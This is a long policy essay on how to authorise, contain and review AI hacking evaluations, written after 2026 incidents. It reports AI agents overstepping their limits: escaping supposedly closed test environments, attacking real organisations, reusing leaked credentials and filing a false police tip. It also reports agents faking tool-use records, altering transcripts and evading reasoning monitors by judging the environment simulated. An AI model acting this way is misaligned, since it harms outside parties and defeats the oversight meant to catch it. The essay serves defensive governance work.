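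The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also separates evaluation from release. Under the engrossed text, an intermediate version of the Act, a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to someone else mainly for research or evaluation. This is sensible, since a developer should not have to publish a release report before seeking an outside opinion. But it means that giving an evaluator an unreleased model with its safeguards off does not trigger the duty to publish that report.

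Federal policy has focused on release. The executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts set 90 days. Access gives officials time to examine a model but no right to refuse its release. The same would be true of the 45 days in the Senate's AI Safety Board bill unless they came with a power to refuse.

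Senator Mark Warner's proposals would give federal agencies a larger role in testing. His bill would create an AI risk board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). He has also proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026).

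The White House accord comes closest to describing the problem. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it includes a specific request that companies make sure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Each company promises technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. However, the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, or require anyone outside the company to see a plan before a run begins.

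The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on accredited auditors, was introduced on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, with three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Under the bill, licensed organisations would assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks and governance are adequate (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Internal use might include testing, so this provision comes closer than any of the other measures to official power over a run. But the Secretary could use this power only in an emergency, and would have to know about the run.

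Anthropic's draft is narrower. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and their models. The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk on the scale of the Illinois definition. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. So the draft's emergency powers would probably have gone unused all summer.

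The federal bills may change substantially. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses in January and that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without her Republican co-author. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus yet on which ideas could become law.

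### What auditors could contribute

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed plan for accreditation, was published before the incidents. It proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information verify developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. One of the paper's four risk categories is unintended behaviour by an AI system, which includes harm to third parties.

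The proposal defines four levels of audit, ranked by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to internal information and a broader view of the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

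They also want a programme to accredit auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants of companies listed on US stock markets. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor.

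An audit of this kind could support run approval without replacing it. An auditor could pick 50 recent runs and compare each authorisation record (the signed document that fixes a run's scope, safeguards and responsible people) with the actual environment. If Irregular's environment had been in the sample, the auditor might have found the open connection months before Anthropic did. But the audit would happen after those runs, so it could protect outsiders only from later ones. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, which would prevent a developer from relying on an audit of last year's model.

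### The case for official approval, and its costs

The main argument for a public authority is that it can decide on behalf of people who otherwise have no say. A legislature can require every developer to apply, give officials the right to inspect, and make those officials answerable to the courts. None of this depends on a developer's goodwill. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) cites a study of nine auditing regimes in which public bodies, or private bodies they appointed, tended to be more involved where risks were high and information was sensitive. The paper is about who should design tests and interpret the results, but the same reasoning applies to approving tests.

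The same study warned that too much public involvement could make a regime less efficient. Thirty days would be a long wait for a developer that plans to release a model in six weeks, and the developer might respond by testing less. The executive order's cut from 90 to 30 days suggests that any official waiting period will face pressure to shrink.

Expertise is an even harder constraint. Much of the knowledge needed to judge a hacking test is in the private sector, as Thurnherr and colleagues note, and governments struggle to hire quickly in a new field. A permit office staffed by generalists would have the same weakness as an ethics committee that can't judge a test's containment. It would also give bad tests official approval, which might make evaluators less careful.

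If officials fill the gap by relying on the companies, they risk capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. California's working groups on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Including the engineers is reasonable because they know the most about the systems, but they will also help write the rules for their own auditors. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, the bill tries to guard against capture by having the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, report every year on whether auditors remain independent.

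The Commerce Department, which would license or register evaluators under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, has itself faced questions. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating a major Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, but outsiders can't judge a regulator whose decisions they don't see. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) makes this argument about the White House's framework for reviewing models and asks the administration to publish it.

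Conflicts between countries have no simple solution. A British evaluator can run an American model on rented machines in Ireland and affect a programmer in Brazil. Each country could claim an interest, and an evaluator could move its tests to wherever permission is easiest to get. DORA's certificates solve a similar problem, but only among countries that share the same law. A useful first step for AI evaluations would be for authorities to share refusals. An evaluator refused permission for a run would have to disclose this when applying elsewhere, and the next authority could ask for the reasons.

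These problems count against having a government office approve every run itself. A better arrangement would be a law forbidding tier 3 and 4 runs without approval from an accredited panel, such as the specialist panel described earlier. The panel would supply the expertise and decide within days. A public regulator would accredit panels, assign them to applicants so that nobody could choose a lenient one, and review a sample of their decisions. It could also suspend an evaluator's permission immediately, as the DMV did with Cruise. Nobody has tried this for AI, and it would work only if the regulator had enough technical staff to recognise a poor decision.

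### Who should authorise a government evaluator?

AISI's incident complicates the case for public control because the evaluator was part of the government, in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. If that department also issued the permits, it would be approving its own tests, and it has an interest in both their results and AISI's reputation.

The same question would arise in the United States if the National Security Agency or NIST began testing every powerful model before release. Government evaluators may also have reasons for secrecy that a company does not, for example when a test uses classified information. An affected party might then never learn which agency's agent had contacted them.

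Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency that wants to hack somebody's device needs a warrant from a minister. An independent Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must normally approve the warrant before it takes effect. In urgent cases, the commissioner reviews it afterwards, within three working days. The principle that a second person outside the department must agree would also suit AISI's tests well, although they are not surveillance and do not fall under these rules.

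The second approval for an AI evaluation should come from a specialist panel rather than a judge alone, with security clearance where a test requires it. Judges can decide whether a risk to outsiders is lawful and proportionate, but few could tell whether a network was properly closed. The panel's members should have fixed terms, so that the department couldn't remove them for refusing approval, and should report to Parliament instead of the minister who funds AISI.

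Such a panel would have seen a plan to give seven models open internet access with their cyber classifiers off and no instruction to leave third parties alone. It might have approved the plan, since the evidence from the July runs did not yet exist. But it would have had good reason to ask when AISI had last reviewed the risk of open access, and whether the agents could have worked with tools installed in advance. AISI now wants evaluators to justify internet access each time. For AISI's own tests, that justification should go to people outside the organisation.

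## What must be shown before a run begins

The evaluator should write the application for approval. The developer supplies what it knows about the model, and any contractor describes the environment. A tier 1 application might need only a page. For tiers 3 and 4, the application has to convince people who did not plan the test and may know the environment only from what they read. Once they sign it, the application becomes the authorisation record, which anyone can later compare with what the evaluator did.

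### The application

Raftari proposes a single record of the objective, model version, targets, tools, credentials, network routes, budget, monitoring, stop conditions and responsible roles. A risk case would cover disabled safeguards, affected third parties and plans for disclosure. The table builds on that proposal, adding a means of compensation and a reason for not using a closed simulation.

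| Item | Evidence that should satisfy the authorising body | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A written question, a scoring method and the decision that depends on the answer | No decision depends on the result |
| Why a closed simulation will not do | Results from a closed version, and the measurement it could not provide | Nobody has tried a closed version |
| Model and disabled safeguards | The exact version, a reason for each safeguard that is off, and the model's results on tests for reckless behaviour | The purpose does not require a safeguard to be off, or the results come from an earlier model |
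| Scope | Lists of permitted targets, actions, data and dates, with everything else forbidden and blocked | Only the prompt enforces the limits |
| Possible affected parties | Every outside service within reach, with its operators and users, and any permissions needed | A route leads to people the evaluator has not considered |
| Monitoring | A trial in which someone planted a forbidden action and timed the alert and the stop | An agent could do harm before the monitor stopped it |
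| Stop conditions | Specific events, automatic where possible, and a rehearsal | Vague conditions that staff would have to debate |
| Responsible people | Names, hours on duty and written authority to stop a run | Nobody with that authority is on duty during the runs |
| Notification plan | A named person, a deadline and contacts for likely affected parties | Each organisation expects the other to make the call |
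| Means of compensation | Insurance or money set aside, and a simple way to claim it | The policy excludes autonomous agents or disabled safeguards |

Official guidance addresses some of this. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, tells outside evaluators to settle their objectives and then write a protocol. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include a risk assessment before each evaluation, and the evaluation should start only when the organisation's own leadership is satisfied.

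In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the guidance is written for laboratories, although none of the outside organisations he lists as victims was training or testing an agent at the time. The objection is partly unfair, since one of the ten practices covers coordination with affected parties. But that practice applies after an incident, and an application has to consider those parties before the run.

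The question about closed simulations will probably cause the most argument. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it can lose the realism that makes the result useful. That is true of some tests, but the same argument would justify live access for almost any hacking test. The authorising body should ask the evaluator to name a particular result that a closed simulation could not produce. If the agents failed in the simulation only because they lacked a tool, the evaluator can install it there.

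The application should include results from tests of the model itself, like one that Anthropic has added to its pre-release checks. Testers give the model a faulty hacking exercise that can't be solved within its scope and watch whether the model goes outside it. A good result is only modest reassurance, because Anthropic had no warning from its earlier checks that its models would behave as they did in the incidents, and the company thinks other gaps probably remain.

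Scope needs careful wording. Anthropic now wants prompts to give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if a misconfigured network makes the claim false. The limits must also cover everything the agents can reach. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not, but did not specify how they were allowed to use the open internet. Forbidding everything not listed would have closed that gap in the wording, and a network block would have enforced the limit.

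Monitoring should be tested in practice because good monitors can fail in unexpected ways. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incident transcripts, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. These results are Anthropic's own, but they are a good reason to judge an agent by its actions. Detection speed also matters. AISI's evaluation began on July 25, and its staff identified the unauthorised activity on July 28, then contained it within about an hour. A plan that promised only a fast response after detection would not have covered most of the delay.

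An affected company should not have to sue to recover the cost of rebuilding its machines. The evaluator and developer should agree in advance who pays first, so the company has one place to claim. They could base the amount on the cost of a plausible incident, including forensic work and staff time. Reviewers should read the exclusions in any insurance policy, because ordinary insurance may not cover an agent whose safeguards the policyholder deliberately turned off.

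### Checks on the environment

The Frontier Model Forum points out that documents describe the intended design, which may differ from the system in operation, as it did with Irregular's environment. The authorising body should therefore ask for test results on six points, all of which mattered in the 2026 incidents.

Evaluators need to check network isolation before every evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged in July that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Its new practices for evaluators allow only one outside connection by default, to the model itself, and keep the keys for that connection outside the environment. The model then looks for weaknesses in the environment and tries to escape while people watch closely. Anthropic wants this done without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA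 issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the federal agencies also recommend having both people and AI attack the controls before anyone relies on them, but using AI only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

A short escape test can give false confidence. Irregular found that its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in the run and often after hundreds of steps. An agent that stays contained for an hour may behave differently on the second day. At least some escape tests should last as long as the planned runs.

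Irregular usually checks its fictional names by searching for real organisations with the same name, but it missed one whose website was not widely known. It now plans to repeat the search before each run, because people keep registering new domains. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, points out that repeating the search helps only if the real domain became relevant after the evaluation was designed, and Irregular has not made clear whether it did.

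An unused name can also be a hazard, because an agent with internet access might register it. Mythos 5 was able to publish its package on PyPI only because the name was unclaimed. Evaluators should use names that no one else can claim, such as domains reserved for examples or domains they have bought. If a reserved domain would make it too obvious that the exercise is a test, they can buy an ordinary one for very little.

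Raftari recommends issuing separate, short-lived credentials with narrow permissions for each run, and using fake ones wherever possible. OpenAI has promised to review credential handling in outside tests. But limiting the evaluator's own credentials does not stop an agent from using others it finds. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. The scope should therefore forbid logging in with credentials the evaluator did not issue, and the environment should block such logins where it can.

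Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible. The best evidence is a recent run in which a person or a script solved the task within the rules. A task that models have repeatedly failed may still be solvable, and evaluators need hard tasks to find the limits of a model's ability, so the agent should also have a permitted way to give up. Raftari would provide explicit options to report that it is blocked, ask for review or end the run, and predicts that these would reduce escape attempts without noticeably lowering scores on solvable tasks. Nobody has tested that prediction. Tests of what a model does when no legitimate solution exists belong in a fully simulated environment. Anthropic has run such tests with a second model generating the response to every action, so that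 the agent had no real system to attack.

Separation between runs is easy to test in a closed environment. The evaluator leaves a harmless marker in one run and checks whether an agent in the next run can find it in any shared folder, package service or log. The federal guidance recommends single-use infrastructure where possible, and Anthropic lists retiring shared internal services among its recent security work. OpenAI, whose agents passed messages through a shared service, promised in July to add "stronger protections around future training and evaluations", which is too general to test. Agents with internet access can also leave notes and accounts on public sites, where resetting machines does not remove them. The evaluator then has to find and remove whatever one run left before starting the next.

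Complete logs matter because reviewers cannot search a transcript they do not know exists. Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after a run. An evaluator can test its logging by running a trial batch and comparing the number of runs started, transcripts saved and runs in the network records. It needs to explain any difference before the real test begins. The logs should also be on a system the agent cannot reach.

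The companies' announcements contain no outside verification of these changes. METR's agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, covers investigating the incidents, not certifying the new controls. OpenAI promised a review in its August statement. Irregular's post included no dates, named owners or criteria for checking its improvements, and Woodward concluded that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." AISI went further by pausing its highest-risk tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) credits Britain's National Cyber Security Centre with supporting the work, but the centre is also part of the government. An authorising body should ask each of the four organisations for test results from the environment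 it plans to use.

### Raftari's framework

Raftari's proposal of September 2026 connects the application to what happens during a run. It has five layers: a precise scope with a safe way out, limited capabilities, independent containment, monitoring, and response. The evaluator converts the signed scope into rules that a computer can enforce, and a checkpoint outside the agent's control tests each consequential action against them. In simplified form, the rule is:

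Allow = permitted type × permitted target × acceptable risk × valid approval

Each term is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a single failure blocks the action. When Opus 4.7 attacked the company that shared a name with its fictional target, the second term would have been 0, whatever the model believed about the name. Publishing a package on PyPI would have failed on both type and target. The last term would block an agent whose approval had expired or applied to another model.

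The rule works only when an action reaches the checkpoint and the checkpoint describes it correctly. OpenAI's agents had permission to use the package service, and a request exploiting a flaw in that service could have looked like a permitted action on a permitted target. The third term also depends on an estimate of risk, and Raftari offers no tested way to make one.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) addresses the related question of what makes an approval valid when an agent prescribes drugs or releases software. Before a high-risk action, separate sources must each confirm one fact, such as a clear drug-interaction check or a successful software test. Each confirmation applies to one particular action and expires after a short time. The system refuses the action if any confirmation is missing.

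Authorising bodies could treat pre-run evidence the same way. Someone other than the network's builder should test it, and the result should apply only to the version of the environment tested and lapse after perhaps a day. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a signature proves only that someone vouched for a claim, which may be wrong or may stop being true before the agent acts. For example, Anthropic and Irregular might both have signed a statement that their environment was offline.

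Raftari also suggests scoring the controls from 0 to 1 in six areas: scope, identity, network, storage, monitoring and response. These areas do not correspond exactly to the five layers. The minimum rule combines the scores by taking the lowest, on the view that one very weak control can undermine the rest. The alternative is to multiply the scores together.

Suppose five of the controls score 0.95 and the sixth, monitoring, scores 0.50. The minimum rule gives 0.50, and multiplication gives 0.95⁵ × 0.50, or about 0.39. Improving one of the strong controls to 1.00 leaves the minimum at 0.50 and raises the product only to 0.41. Improving monitoring to 0.95 raises the minimum to 0.95 and the product to 0.74. Under both methods, then, improving the weak control raises the score most. The two scores differ more when several controls are weak. If all six scored 0.50, the minimum would still be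 0.50, but the product would fall below 0.02.

If each score is the probability that a control works, the product is the probability that all six work, provided their failures are independent, meaning that one control's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. Without that assumption, the probability in the example could be anywhere from 0.25, if no two controls ever failed together, to 0.50, if their failures overlapped as much as possible. The minimum rule therefore gives the most optimistic figure consistent with the scores, so it is poorly suited to a cautious assessment.

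Neither figure is necessarily the chance that outsiders stay safe. If the controls back one another up, so that an agent harms someone only when all six fail, and the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 0.05⁵ × 0.50, or about 1 in 6.4 million. That number depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. Two controls that each fail in 5% of runs fail together in 1 run in 400 if they are independent, but in 1 run in 20 if both rely on the same service and fail whenever it does. OpenAI's package service was a shared weakness of this kind, because its flaws affected both the network boundary and the separation between runs.

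The scores also need evidence. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 60 independent tests with no failures to support a claim that a control fails at most 5% of the time. It is not obvious what would count as one test of "response."

Raftari states that the framework "has not yet been empirically validated" and describes the mathematics as a specification for research. The framework is based on public accounts of a few incidents, many written by the organisations involved. Raftari proposes testing it on simulated networks and accepts that ordinary controls should be preferred if they work as well for less money. Until it has been tested, an authorising body could reasonably adopt the four-part rule, which is a stricter form of ordinary access control, but should not use a score passing some threshold as grounds for approving a run.

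### Contracts between developers and evaluators

Anthropic and Irregular each failed to notice that the environment was online. According to ComplexDiscovery, public reporting does not disclose the terms of their contract, so it is unknown whether the contract made either of them responsible for checking. A good contract would name one organisation to perform each duty and another to check it. The division below is one reasonable way to assign these duties.

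| Duty | Who performs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing that the network is closed | Supplier of the environment | Evaluator and developer, each with its own test |
| Turning off safeguards | Developer | Evaluator, by recording the configuration it receives |
| Writing the scope and prompt | Evaluator | Developer |
| Watching and stopping runs | Evaluator | Developer, using its own records of the model's activity |
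| Contacting affected parties | One organisation named in the contract | The other organisation, by a fixed deadline |
| Keeping records | Evaluator and supplier | Developer, by asking for past runs at random |

Raftari also recommends that contracts forbid the use of real targets without explicit approval and set deadlines for reporting incidents. The developer should supply information about the model's abilities and recommend controls, but should not influence the evaluator's conclusions. That limit matters because a developer who dislikes an evaluation could use a safety check to delay it. The contract could let the developer block a run by identifying a containment problem in writing, but give it no say over the method or findings.

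The checks also need time. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations. If the contract does not reserve part of that time for testing the environment, the evaluator must rush or skip the checks to meet its deadline. The developer sets the release date, so it should pay for the extra hours.

The commentary in SC Media proposes a dated record for every run, covering the version of the environment, the network access actually in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards, and where to find the evidence. The record should also show whether customers shared any part of the system. A contract promising that "the environment is isolated" is no substitute, because records matter most after the test, and this one has to be useful if that promise turns out to be false.

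The same commentary proposes two rights for customers. An evaluator that finds a serious fault in an environment would have to tell every customer whose runs used it, even if it found the fault during someone else's test. Customers could also ask the evaluator to check their past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result. Large developers may get such answers anyway because evaluators depend on their business, but a small company probably needs the right in writing. The evaluator can answer without naming its other customers.

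These rights are useful only while the records exist. Anthropic found its January incident in August, by which time an evaluator that deleted logs after 90 days would have destroyed the evidence. Keeping records for at least two years seems sensible, though personal data that agents collected should be stored separately and deleted sooner where the law requires it. The authorising body should see these terms before it approves a run. It should also receive any later notice of a fault, since it may have approved other tests in the same environment.

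### When approval becomes a formality

Reviewers can approve a complete application without really examining it, even if nobody behaves badly. Most applications will be sound, so a quick approval will usually be correct. Each application looks much like the last, with a new model and new dates. The network report is long, the applicant's summary is short and clear, and a release depends on the decision. After 50 uneventful approvals, a reviewer may no longer expect to find anything wrong with the next application.

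According to Irregular, existing monitors flag most of the attacks that a hacking test is supposed to include. A reviewer who sees hundreds of these false alarms can easily dismiss the one warning that matters. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings after its reviewers made mistakes with training environments. Authorising bodies could similarly require a written reason whenever a reviewer accepts a failed check.

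Raftari recommends giving reviewers a concise summary, a way to verify the target, any warning signs, enough time, and the power to reject or change a request. These conditions are sensible, but providing them does not show whether reviewers use them. The approval rate does not show this either, because 98% approval might mean that applicants prepare well or that reviewers do not read the requests.

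Seeded applications, the planted rule-breaking proposals described earlier as a test of a developer's own reviewers, would provide better evidence. Besides counting rejections, Raftari would measure reviewers' workload and how long they take. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans. To test an authorising body, someone outside the panel could copy a real application and introduce one serious fault. For example, the network test might come from an earlier version of the environment, the scope might name a company without listing its addresses, or the person with authority to stop the run might be on leave. Reviewers would know that some applications are seeded, but not which ones. The organiser would withdraw each seeded application after the decision so that no unsafe run could start.

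Suppose a panel rejects 18 of 20 seeded applications. Its measured success rate is 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 68% and 99%. Even if it rejected all 20, it might still miss about 14% of such faults. A single panel may receive only a few tier 3 and 4 applications a month, so a regulator should run the same test across several panels and combine the results.

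A panel could also catch every faulty application by refusing everything. The organiser therefore has to include sound applications, count how many the panel rejects, and check that its reasons for refusing the faulty ones match the planted faults. A panel that refuses 18 of 20 faulty applications and 2 of 40 sound ones can tell them apart fairly well. If it refuses 30 of the 40 sound ones, it is refusing most applications of either kind, and evaluators would soon look for ways around it.

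Reviewers will be best at catching faults that somebody has already thought of, such as a name that matches a real company's. Before July, few people would have thought to plant a package service that agents could use as a message board. The organiser should add new kinds of fault as investigators identify them, and occasionally ask a security engineer to invent one that has not yet caused an incident.

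## Stopping, notifying and reporting after an incident

Before a run starts, an evaluator should have stop conditions, people authorised to act on them, and a plan for contacting outsiders. If an incident happens, the evaluator has seven duties, in roughly this order: halt related runs, limit the harm, preserve the evidence, identify and tell affected parties, report to the authorities, repair or compensate, and decide whether to resume. Some of these duties overlap. Staff should copy a machine's records before rebuilding it, and they should not wait for a complete account before warning anyone.

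### Who does what

The halt has to extend beyond the run that triggered the alert. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Casar (2026) writes that agents first breached the company's internet boundary on May 26, and that its security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5. Evaluations continued each time. Raftari identifies the June 27 signal as port scanning, in which a program checks machines for open connections. The intrusion into Hugging Face began 13 days later. Stopping every run that used the package service until somebody understood the scanning would probably have prevented the intrusion.

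When a supplier provides the environment, the halt may have to cover its other customers too. Irregular said that its customers' public disclosures all traced to one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. A developer that discovers such a fault can stop its own tests, but only the supplier can stop every customer's, and the developer may not know who else uses the environment.

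The division of duties below assumes that the developer, evaluator and supplier are three separate organisations.

| Duty | Who acts | What the others do |
|---|---|---|
| Halt related runs | The evaluator stops its own runs, and the supplier stops all customers' runs in the affected environment | The developer cuts off the model if the evaluator is slow |
| Limit the harm | The evaluator revokes the credentials it issued and helps to remove whatever agents left on public sites | The supplier closes the route, and the developer looks for the same behaviour elsewhere |
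| Preserve evidence | The evaluator keeps transcripts, the supplier keeps network records, and the developer keeps the exact model | All three suspend routine deletion |
| Tell affected parties | The organisation named in the contract, or the evaluator if the contract is silent | The others confirm by a fixed deadline that the message arrived |
| Report to authorities | The organisation on which the law places the duty, usually the developer | The others supply the facts in time |
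| Repair or compensate | Whoever agreed in advance to pay first | The others settle their shares later |
| Decide whether to resume | The body that authorised the run | All three supply test results |

It makes sense for the evaluator to contact affected parties by default, because it usually holds the transcripts, which show what the agent touched. Many contracts probably don't assign this task. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a May 2026 NIST workshop, attended by more than 400 people, identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. Two organisations contacting the same victim would cause some confusion, but much less harm than each leaving it to the other.

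A developer that tests its own model on its own machines, as OpenAI did, holds almost every duty itself, and nobody outside can tell whether it has carried them out. If an incident in a tier 1 or tier 2 environment reaches an outsider, that also shows the tier was wrong, so an outside body should decide whether the evaluation resumes.

### Detection, private notice and public disclosure

An organisation can be slow to detect an incident, notify the people affected, or tell the public. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) makes a similar distinction when discussing the Philadelphia police tip. Slow detection usually means weak monitoring. A long delay between detection and notification is more likely to result from a decision, or from nobody being responsible for making one.

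The dates in the table come mainly from Raftari, Hoefer and TechRadar. Periods in brackets run from the first unauthorised action.

| Case | When it happened | Developer's detection | Private notice | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 10–13, 2026 | July 19, and linked to Hugging Face on July 20 (9 to 10 days) | By July 21, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI (11 days) |
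| Google: three organisations | May 2026 | No date published; Irregular describes a notification in late July | Google says that the organisations received notice, but gives no date | September 2026, through the press (about four months) |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January 2026 | August 2026 (about seven months) | By September 9 | September 9 (about eight months) |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police tip | July 18, 2026 | About September 28 (72 days) | Early October | October 9 (83 days) |

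OpenAI's delay was the shortest, but Hugging Face's own detection helped shorten it. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI that Hugging Face had detected and disrupted the activity and begun investigating before OpenAI made contact (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). A victim with weaker defences might have waited much longer.

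In both of Anthropic's cases, most of the delay came before discovery. A law requiring Anthropic to notify the police within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened an 83-day delay by about a week at most. Better monitoring could have shortened it by two months. Google's delay is harder to interpret, because the three organisations may have heard about the incident long before the public did. Google reportedly saw no need for an early public statement because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage.

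The table omits the State Department visa applications because reports give conflicting dates for them. PJ Media dated 19 of the 20 to August 2025. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), citing The New York Times, dates all 20 to between May and August 2026. Anthropic detected this group of incidents in late September 2026, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The oldest application therefore went undetected for either four to five months or about thirteen.

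### What delay costs an affected party

Two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted in July had not detected the intrusions. Until they heard from Anthropic, they had no reason to change the passwords its models had used, search for anything left behind, or warn their own customers. The evaluator cannot do all of this for them. The TechRadar commentary points out that the federal guidance tells laboratories to revoke credentials "under the organization's control." A victim has to revoke its own credentials and look for any new app permissions, published packages or notes to other agents that a model may have left.

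Delay also destroys evidence, because many organisations keep detailed access logs for only about 90 days, according to the same commentary. A victim with that policy would have deleted its records of Anthropic's January incident by the start of May, about three months before Anthropic found it. When Anthropic detected the false tip, the Philadelphia police would have had 18 days left before their logs were deleted. OpenAI told Australia about the intrusion into its health portal after 84 days, which would have left six days, though it is unclear whether that agent was under evaluation. Once the logs are gone, the victim has to rely on the developer's account of what the agent did and can do little to check a claim that nothing else happened.

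Even a victim that notices an intrusion may investigate the wrong thing. Hugging Face treated the attack as the work of an unknown adversary for at least five days and reported it to law enforcement. During that time, the organisation that could have explained the attack was still working out its own involvement.

Within 24 hours of identifying an affected party, an evaluator could send it a warning with the times, the systems and accounts touched, any credentials used and the name of someone to call. A full record could follow. Police sometimes ask victims of computer break-ins to keep quiet so as not to alert the criminals, but that reason mostly disappears when the evaluator controls the agents and can stop them. Uncertainty is a better reason for caution, since early accounts are often wrong. Casar complains that the Hugging Face attack was far larger than OpenAI's initial disclosures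 suggested. But the evaluator can label its warning as provisional. Public disclosure may have to wait longer if it would reveal a flaw that a software vendor has not yet fixed.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on October 16 cover most of this sequence. They centre on control incidents. According to National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures. These must be limits that the operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The definition therefore excludes actions caused mainly by prompt injection, in which someone plants commands in material that the agent reads.

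A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system or its information, and a control incident by its source, an AI system, so one event can be both. Hoefer notes that an event can be a control incident even if it affects no one outside the developer, so the breach of OpenAI's internet boundary on May 26 would probably have qualified before anyone outside OpenAI was harmed.

Including implicit limits matters in the Philadelphia case because the model's instructions did not forbid submitting forms, but nobody could reasonably have read that as permission to invent a sighting for a murder inquiry. Opus 4.7's attack on a company with the same name as its fictional target is a less clear case, because the model's instructions in the exercise were to attack something with that name. The guidance lists exploiting a weakness introduced by human error as an example of a control incident,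 which suggests that an operator's mistake does not exclude an event from the definition.

A near-miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. An example would be a supposedly closed environment that was online for a week without any agent using the connection.

To preserve evidence, the agencies recommend keeping model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), earlier saved versions, the environment, network logs, and any actions the controls rejected. Logs should be timestamped and tamper-resistant because agents may falsify them. According to Casar's letter, investigators found that OpenAI's agents had faked records of their tool use and tried to alter transcripts. Participants at the NIST workshop also warned that an AI system may respond differently if someone repeats the same conditions, so rerunning the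 system may not replace the original records. The guidance recommends that people verify the key facts, and that any AI used to cross-check them come from a different model family.

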